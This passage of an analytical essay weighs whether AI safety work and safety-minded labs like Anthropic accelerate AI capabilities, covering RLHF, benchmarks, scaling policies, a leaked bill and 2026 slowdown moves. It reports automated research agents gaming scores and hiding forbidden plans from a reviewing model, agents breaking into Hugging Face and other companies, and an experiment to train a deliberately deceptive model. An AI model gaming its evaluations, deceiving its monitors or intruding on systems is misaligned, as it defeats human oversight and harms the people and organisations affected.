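Christiano doubted that the field would have gone long without RLHF. The team that built ChatGPT worked under John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and that the only other lab with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone.

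Another critic argued that replaceability doesn't justify Christiano's work on RLHF, because the work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right that the critic's argument omits the benefit. But replaceability doesn't help Christiano much either. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without him, his work added two years of both commercial use and the safety research that depends on it, and a shorter gap would reduce both.

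### Hidden capabilities and hidden problems

Christiano also thought that holding back RLHF would have created an overhang like the one Bostrom fears from unused compute. People would have underestimated language models for longer and spent less on them, then increased spending abruptly once they realised this. He would rather the first AI systems that can transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a lower starting cost leaves more room for a sudden jump. He guessed that this effect cancels most of the benefit of any delay. A commenter replied that people could still choose not to rush after learning what the models could do. But that discovery set off a race, and avoiding one would have required much more coordination than developers managed in 2023.

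Some critics also worried that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to produce answers that look good to people, and some of those answers are wrong or harmful. Developers might then believe too early that their models are safe. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the raw behaviour, and that without RLHF companies would have used cruder fixes that hide problems just as well. He also thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

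The deepest disagreement is about whether training on human judgements can ever lead to safe superhuman AI. Christiano conceded that if the approach is hopeless, most of RLHF's benefits aren't real, which is a powerful argument against it. He thought the arguments that it is hopeless could show that failure is plausible, but not that its probability is 90% rather than 50%. Someone who puts the probability closer to 90% should think that RLHF's benefits don't justify losing even a few days.

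### Scaling laws and GPT-3

A more serious charge is that safety-minded staff at OpenAI, besides working on RLHF, helped make models more capable. Dario Amodei oversaw the early RLHF work and wanted to try it on language models, but OpenAI's first one, GPT-1, was too weak. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. His group helped train larger models partly for this reason, so safety research created demand for more capable systems.

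In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published "scaling laws", formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and its compute. In one of them, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the model's average prediction error (its loss) by about 11%. This relationship held over a huge range of compute, so a company could estimate the result of an expensive training run before paying for it. Four of these researchers were among Anthropic's seven founders.

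Amodei then argued for training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a supercomputer Microsoft was building for OpenAI, when a few dozen chips counted as large scale. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. According to Hao, Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release, and use its lead to make the model safe.

Critics say OpenAI's lead didn't last and other companies followed its example. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same. An enlarged GPT-2 had already helped convince Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft before it invested $1 billion in OpenAI. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have come at least a few years later.

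Defenders reply that scaling didn't depend on people worried about safety. One participant in the debate about Christiano's post noted that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and that Alec Radford's work on GPT-1 had nothing to do with alignment. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all supported GPT-3 for their own reasons. Christiano objected more generally that critics credit many separate events with huge effects on AI investment, and that these effects add up to far more than the total.

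Google's behaviour supports the critics on timing. The company had the transformer, the money and the chips, but its leaders didn't commit to one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. This suggests that large-scale training would have come later without OpenAI, though it doesn't show how much OpenAI's decision to scale up depended on its safety-minded staff.

However, GPT-3 is a poor example of a spillover. Its builders set out to make a more capable model, which is capabilities research whatever their motives. GPT-3 is evidence against funding or joining an organisation that plans to build frontier models in order to study them, but it is much weaker evidence against research that tests existing models.

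### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

One difficulty for donors is that work labelled as safety research can mostly improve capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, several of whom worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, looked for signs of this in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

The researchers scored the general capability of 26 chat models using 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each model's score was a weighted combination of its test results, and the researchers used principal component analysis to find the weights that best separated the models. This score explained about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated,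 and −1 means they are reversed. In the table, a higher benchmark result always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on overseeing AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
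| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with capability.

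Small choices in measurement can change how closely a safety measure appears to track capabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. But the Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 0.20.

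These results show that more capable models do better on some safety tests, but not that safety researchers made models more capable. Safety work could still advance capabilities, because a team can improve its TruthfulQA result by training a larger model and calling it progress on safety. But a team could also improve the result without advancing capabilities, by keeping the model fixed and changing only its behaviour.

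The results also suggest that some safety work achieves less than it appears to. If a problem shrinks as models grow, developers will reduce it anyway to make better products, so a donor who pays for the same improvement changes little. Sycophancy and knowledge useful for weapons increase with scale, so they need separate work. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without established benchmarks, such as research into models' internal workings, and the models they tested are now more than two years old.

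Ren and colleagues give three explanations for why some work is mislabelled as safety research. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to appear responsible, and researchers describe their projects in terms that will attract grants. The last explanation applies directly to donors, who can ask applicants how closely their measure of success correlates with a model's general capability.

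### Can a safety nonprofit increase the risk?

Safety nonprofits avoid the most direct ways of speeding up capabilities because they have no model to sell and can rarely afford to train one near the frontier. But critics have argued for more than a decade that these organisations can do harm.

Holden Karnofsky made an early version of the argument in 2012, when he ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one that would pursue a precisely defined good. Karnofsky thought any powerful AI designed to maximise such a goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, since a small mistake in the definition could be catastrophic. He preferred AI that works as a tool, offering information and leaving people to act on it. In his view, an institute that helped someone build a goal-maximising AI could make a disaster more likely.

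The institute's defenders replied that it was studying the very danger of a badly defined goal. They also doubted that tools and agents would stay separate, because a sufficiently capable tool starts to behave like an agent. Developers later turned chatbots into agents within a few years, which supports this second point. Karnofsky's position softened enough for Open Philanthropy to make its 2016 grant to the institute.

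The institute's largest effect on capabilities probably came from drawing attention to powerful AI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through the institute's annual conference. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reasons to tease a prominent critic, but the institute did help DeepMind find funding. This effect was probably greatest when few people took AGI seriously. A nonprofit that warns about powerful AI in 2026 can tell investors little they don't already know about its potential.

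By 2018 the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was worried enough about speeding up AI capabilities to keep most new research private by default. Its researchers could then pursue an idea without first asking whether it might help someone build a more capable system. But outside experts could no longer check or build on most of the work, and donors had to trust MIRI's own account of its progress. In 2020 MIRI reported that this line of research had largely failed, and it later turned to policy and public communication. Secrecy may have prevented some harm, but it also made the lack of progress harder to notice early.

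Public evaluations raise a similar problem. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition, because developers try to beat each other's results. If a nonprofit publishes a test of whether a model can complete a long software project unaided, regulators learn how close models are to working without supervision, but developers can use the same test to train for that ability, which customers also want. Nonprofits can reduce this risk by keeping the test questions private and publishing only the results. A test of dishonesty or sycophancy doesn't have this drawback, because training models to do well on it makes them safer if the test is good.

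Training programmes can speed up capabilities because some of their graduates take capabilities jobs. Suppose a programme recruits 110 people who would otherwise have worked outside AI, and ten become safety researchers while 100 take capabilities jobs. The earlier estimates were that a safety researcher adds 13 hours of safety progress over five years and a capabilities worker takes away 1.3 hours of preparation, so the two groups cancel out at 130 hours each. If the graduates who take capabilities jobs are ten times as productive as an average worker, the programme breaks even only when half of its graduates go into safety.

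Graduates who join an AI developer don't always work on capabilities, so the employer's name is a poor measure of a programme's results. Donors can judge a programme better by asking what its graduates work on and what they would have done without it.

Most safety projects probably speed up capabilities much less than RLHF did. Christiano argues that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they should account for little of its progress. The danger is that a few rare projects could speed it up a lot. If one safety researcher in 1,000 produced a result that brought advanced AI forward by four weeks, the average would be about 40 minutes per researcher, far less than the 13 hours each adds. If one in 50 did, the average would be just over 13 hours and the benefit would disappear. One in 50 seems too high for research on testing or security, but less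 obviously so for a team that works on making models more helpful.

### When AI does the safety research

Advances in capabilities also help safety, because stronger models can do safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in work connected with Anthropic. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. It then saw the model's results on several safety benchmarks and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

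The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The experiment rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. It did not reject methods that improved those abilities, so it doesn't rule out capability gains from the safety work.

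Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long would cost around $130, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of chips. Eight hours of one person's work cost up to $1,200. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have done well by luck.

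In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best method used only about 2,400 examples. Chen and colleagues warn that they measured only the ten faults they were trying to fix, and that further training on other tasks might undo the gains.

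This work also counts in favour of RLHF. For power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods trained the model on preferences between answers, an approach derived from RLHF. Christiano had predicted that later safety research would build on RLHF, though that research has not yet solved the harder problem of supervising work that people can't judge.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed their proposals. The team reported no methods from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might.

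The faults in the experiment all had benchmarks, which made it easy to tell whether a method worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much important alignment research is harder to check. Even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Such research could increase the risk, because a falsely reassured developer will release a model that it could have delayed had it known the work had failed.

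Even reliable automation helps only if it speeds up safety research enough. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities in some areas, because the worst failures may appear only when an AI works independently for days, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Suppose researchers need 24 months at the present pace to build a dangerous system and 24 months to learn to control it. If AI makes capabilities research four times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the dangerous system arrives after six months and the means of control after eight. Nobody can control the system for those two months, a gap that would not exist at the present pace.

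## Does a safety-minded company at the frontier slow the race or speed it up?

Several of the people who built GPT-3 later founded Anthropic, which also builds frontier models, partly for the sake of safety. An extra competitor tends to make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Anthropic's founders hoped to outweigh that effect by changing how every developer behaves.

### Anthropic's theory

Anthropic set out its reasoning in 2023 in *Core Views on AI Safety*. Its first argument is that safety research can't consist only of theory and needs the most advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that July. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was then planning to train a version of Claude to deceive its users. The model would have a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger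 wanted to know whether RLHF would remove the deception, a question that a weak model can't settle. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him that simple deception might disappear in training just because it is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did disappear, he might just not have tried hard enough to create it.

This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but a weaker reason for them to build one. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff without training any frontier model itself. Chen and colleagues tested their safety methods mostly on small open models, although they used frontier models as the researchers. The main difficulty with relying on access is that developers can refuse it and outsiders can rarely change how a large model is trained.

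The second part of the theory is that a safety-minded company can influence its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it. He expects good practice to spread in a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract the best staff. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

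Amodei's most specific example is hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

### Whether rivals followed

Scaling policies are the best-known case of possible imitation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its own policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic. But the British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea, so some version would probably have appeared without Anthropic. Anthropic's main contribution may have been showing rivals early on that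 they could publish such a policy and still compete.

The hiring story is better evidence in that it describes how the influence works as well as when the change happened, but it still depends on the word of Anthropic's chief executive. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

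A quicker response came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He also said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so it had reasons to act regardless of Anthropic. But the incident alone doesn't easily explain why OpenAI promised the specific measure Anthropic had just announced.

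### The price of being in front

Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a note that a company in second place can still lead by example, though less powerfully.

Anthropic is moving fast. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI's help with the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that delegating AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work.

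Anthropic's own speed is only indirect evidence about the field. Critics also need to show that its progress makes its rivals go faster, and for this they mostly offer arguments rather than evidence. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice, and draws other companies into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the best current safety practice is woefully inadequate.

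Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but argues that the company makes building AI respectable. If a company that worries this much goes ahead, others may feel free to do the same. Rob Miles, a YouTuber who debated him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. Albergotti (2025) reports both views in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

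Amodei's estimates imply that speeding up the field could do a lot of harm. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If one extra year would halve it, each extra month lowers the risk by about one percentage point, and a company that brings dangerous AI forward by three months raises it from 25% to about 28%. The company's influence on rivals would have to reduce the risk by a ninth to cancel this out.

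Amodei would answer that time was less valuable in the past. He compares safety work on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, any acceleration Anthropic caused in its first years mainly left institutions less time to prepare, while the same acceleration does much more harm now.

### The pledge to pause

In the 2023 version of the RSP, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy grouped those safeguards into levels. Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

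In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that a company that holds back alone lets less careful ones get ahead. This may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment and already had strong competitors. The change also weakens the claim that good practice spreads by example, since the company that set the example has withdrawn its most demanding promise.

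In autumn 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had supplemented the RSP with a second, weaker framework that has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Other criticisms concerned growth, including $500 billion in compute deals, a team to design its own chips, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. He also criticised Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

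Amodei defended both policy documents as necessary for flexibility and described the growth as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He agreed that the company could have handled the remark about second place better. The remark also conflicts with his own note that second place still allows some influence.

He replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June. It gave selected partners early access so they could fix security holes before attackers had similar tools. He thinks this probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic also blocks so many biology questions that scientists joke about it and competitors advertise their looser rules, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly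 but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Holding back a product gives defenders more time and rivals less to copy, but it does little to delay more dangerous systems if the company continues development internally. While the public waited for Mythos, for example, Anthropic could still use it to develop the next model.

### The draft bill

Anthropic has also tried to shape the law, which could bind rivals more firmly than its example can. In 2025 it supported SB 53, a California law on the safety of frontier models, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It also drafted a federal bill and circulated it in Congress, and the bill leaked in autumn 2026.

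Wiblin said the draft would let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not defer to the regulator. Wiblin thought it unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

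Any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Keeping a model stopped for a full year would take nine successful cases. If the government had an 80% chance of winning each one, and the results were independent, it would have a 13% chance of winning all nine. Judges who had already seen the evidence would probably rule more consistently than that, but the developer would still have nine chances to win.

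The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would have cancelled most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. One clause would have taken away states' power to halt a dangerous model, but a drafting gap left it without effect. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a similar proposal. He later called the draft stronger in some respects, but not clearly better than passing nothing.

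Wiblin can see why Anthropic did not want to give the federal government wide discretion. Some officials in the Trump administration have been very hostile to the company and might use such powers to extract political concessions. But he argues this is a reason to leave more power with the states, or at least to let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

After the criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. The company promised to revise the language on state laws, though at first it offered only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. In his November essay, Amodei went further, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states add to it in most areas. He also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching progress on safety.

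The leaked draft is strong evidence that a safety-minded company will not always seek the strictest rules for itself. It also suggests that outside pressure can change Anthropic's position within weeks. It is not yet clear whether Anthropic will lobby for its new position as hard as it did for the draft.

### With and without Anthropic

When Carlsmith decided to join Anthropic in November 2025, he imagined the AI landscape of the time with and without the company, and felt worse about the version without it. He believes frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as showing how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do these things, and that this outweighs its part in shortening timelines and intensifying the race.

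He admits that he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He was about to join the company, but he didn't share all of its opinions. He worries more about AI escaping control than he thinks most of its staff do, and he might have pushed harder for regulation.

Another critic reaches the opposite conclusion and calls Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists. The critic argues that they sped up AI twice, first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a company that competed on capabilities, and that each step shortened the time to dangerous AI so much that no later good deed could make up for it. The critic is deliberately making the case against the company and does not claim to be balanced.

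The first of these charges concerns what the founders did before Anthropic existed, so it matters for judging them but isn't an effect of the company. The second charge is weaker for Anthropic's early years than for later ones. By its own account, Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT appeared and chose not to release it, so it did not start the commercial boom.

The two comparisons also start at different dates. Carlsmith considers what would happen if Anthropic disappeared now, while the critic objects to decisions made years earlier. Both could be right, since founding Anthropic might have been a mistake and closing it now might still make things worse. Closing it would not undo the acceleration that has already happened, and the company's safety staff and influence would be lost. Someone deciding whether to work there today needs Carlsmith's comparison, but the critic's is more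 useful to a donor considering a similar new company.

Even the present is hard to compare with a world without Anthropic, because the comparison depends on where its people, customers and computers would go. Without the company, much of its revenue would probably go to OpenAI and Google, which would spend part of it on their own models. Removing Anthropic would therefore slow the field by less than its size suggests. It would also leave fewer leading developers, which usually reduces the risk in the racing model.

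### The most optimistic founder

The critic's comparison raises a general problem with starting a safety-minded developer, which Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can take an action that affects everyone, the group with the most favourable estimate of its effects decides whether it happens. The action may then happen even if most of the groups correctly think it harmful.

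Suppose founding another frontier company would do one unit of harm. Each group that could found one estimates the effect, with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit, and goes ahead if it expects a benefit. A single group would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one group does so rises quickly with the number of groups.

| Groups able to found a company | Chance that at least one does | Benefit each must expect to keep the chance at 16% |
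|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | More than 0 |
| 2 | 29% | More than 0.4 |
| 5 | 58% | More than 0.8 |
| 10 | 82% | More than 1.1 |

One remedy, shown in the last column, is for each group to demand a larger expected benefit when others could also act. Another is to vote. If five groups founded a company only when at least three expected it to help, the chance of the mistake would fall from 58% to 3%. A would-be founder can get some of the same protection by asking why others with the same fears turned down the same opportunity.

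OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI all began largely because their founders feared what would happen if someone else built powerful AI first. Each new company then gave later founders another rival to fear. This looks like the curse, but the table exaggerates it for Anthropic because its founders had read the same books and worked in the same building as many of the people who might have objected, so the two groups' errors weren't independent. The harm from a new competitor also depends on how many already exist, and OpenAI and DeepMind were both well established when Anthropic started in 2021.

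The unilateralist's curse makes founders' confidence poor evidence that starting a company will help, but it doesn't show that founding Anthropic was wrong, since the most optimistic group is sometimes correct. The curse also affects starting and stopping differently, because a single group can add a competitor to the race but can't end the race by leaving it.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December 2026. He argued that the company keeps advancing the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He feared this gives Anthropic a lasting incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because a kinder view would undermine its reason for staying ahead. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which summarises a Business Insider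 report on the letter, adds that he left partly because he was no longer convinced that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

Zarkesh thinks the Race to the Top has failed because Anthropic has alienated the companies it hoped to influence. He was annoyed that Amodei's latest essay gave only one sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, and urges Anthropic's staff to meet more people from other companies.

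His argument fits the racing model, in which greater enmity makes the leader cut more precautions. Anthropic could also reduce the harm he describes without giving up its models or revenue. But he has little direct evidence of how Anthropic's attitude affected decisions at other companies. He relies on his time there and on conversations with hundreds of people in AI and the media after he left. He also accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, and some of that distrust may be justified.

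Zarkesh praised the company's research, its work on regulation, the sacrifices it has made for safety and its habit of hiring altruistic people. But he objects to the belief that those people must stay ahead in the race.

### Slowing down in 2026

In September, Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI models. He said AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and he cited the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

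He proposed outside evaluators at every frontier company, then agreed limits among developers in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

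Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will recover part of the lost time.

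These steps differ a lot in size. If Anthropic is now moving twice as fast as a year ago, stopping completely for six weeks would reduce its progress over the next year by about 12%, leaving it nearly 1.8 times as fast as a year ago. The 14-day wait probably slows it less. If a new model makes research 20% faster, waiting two weeks to use it loses just under three days of work at the old speed.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Such small gaps also make it dangerous to delay alone. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and the other developers didn't slow down too, the delay would halve that lead, and the racing model implies that a closer race puts more pressure on everyone.

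The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, though other news may have contributed. If a company can delay a model without its share price falling, its rivals have less of an excuse not to do the same. The rise also makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic sacrificed anything.

OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November it published figures on how well its models predict text, which it had kept private because they help competitors. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of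 perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the number of options fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity score until they can understand and monitor their models better. He expects new and unknown abilities to emerge between 0.7 and 0.68, and thinks AI could help produce a rush of advances in training as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But he did not say exactly what developers would have to achieve before going lower or who would check, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out.

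Perplexity also misses improvements from later stages of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, so almost three years of progress came from those later stages. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved between 2023 and late 2025. Scores are also hard to compare across companies, which divide text into pieces differently.

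On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's offers are therefore about what all developers should do together, while Anthropic has also accepted a specific delay on its own.

**Other developers** have done less in public. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, backed OpenAI's measure and published a score of 0.819 for one of his company's models, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Google supported the September proposal, but it did not disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it four months later.

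### Evidence that could decide between the two sides

Anthropic's defenders would have a much stronger case if rivals adopted its burdensome safety measures without being prompted by a law or an accident of their own. If Google delayed training, that would be stronger evidence than another published policy, because Google would lose something by delaying. Amodei's account of hiring would be more credible if a rival's recruiters or managers said that candidates' preferences had changed the company's plans.

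The critics' case depends on how other companies react when Anthropic moves ahead. If internal records showed that OpenAI or Google had brought forward a training run or cut short its tests because of a new Claude model, it would be much harder to dispute that Anthropic speeds up the field. Such records sometimes become public in lawsuits, as OpenAI's early emails did. Most of the critics' case would fail if the records showed that rivals set their budgets and schedules with little regard to Anthropic.

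A third kind of evidence is about whether a company has to lead the field to influence the others. OpenAI's disclosure of its perplexity figures went beyond what Anthropic had published, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo remarked at the time. If Anthropic now publishes comparable figures, that would suggest that any developer near the front can get others to adopt better practices, and would weaken the argument that Anthropic must keep its lead.

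January 2027 will provide an early test. Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety, but he has left that judgement to the company. If the company extended the delay while OpenAI was catching up, it would be making the kind of sacrifice that it promised in the 2023 policy and that the 2026 version no longer requires.

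## Can employees change what an AI company does?

Anthropic's staff have some power over its leaders, because a company that loses its researchers can't build its next model. Outsiders, by contrast, can't force Anthropic to extend its training delay.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whose organisation gets worse can object from inside, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. An objection carries more weight if the person making it might leave. But the people who care most are often the first to leave, so fewer remain to object. Hirschman also noticed that when an organisation's work affects everyone, people who leave are still affected by it. A researcher who resigns from an AI company still has to live with what it builds, and so has a reason to keep arguing from outside.

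### An open letter that executives signed

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

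The list had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It later reached at least 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That would imply about 14,000 to 17,000 staff in total, which is plausible given the size of OpenAI and Anthropic.

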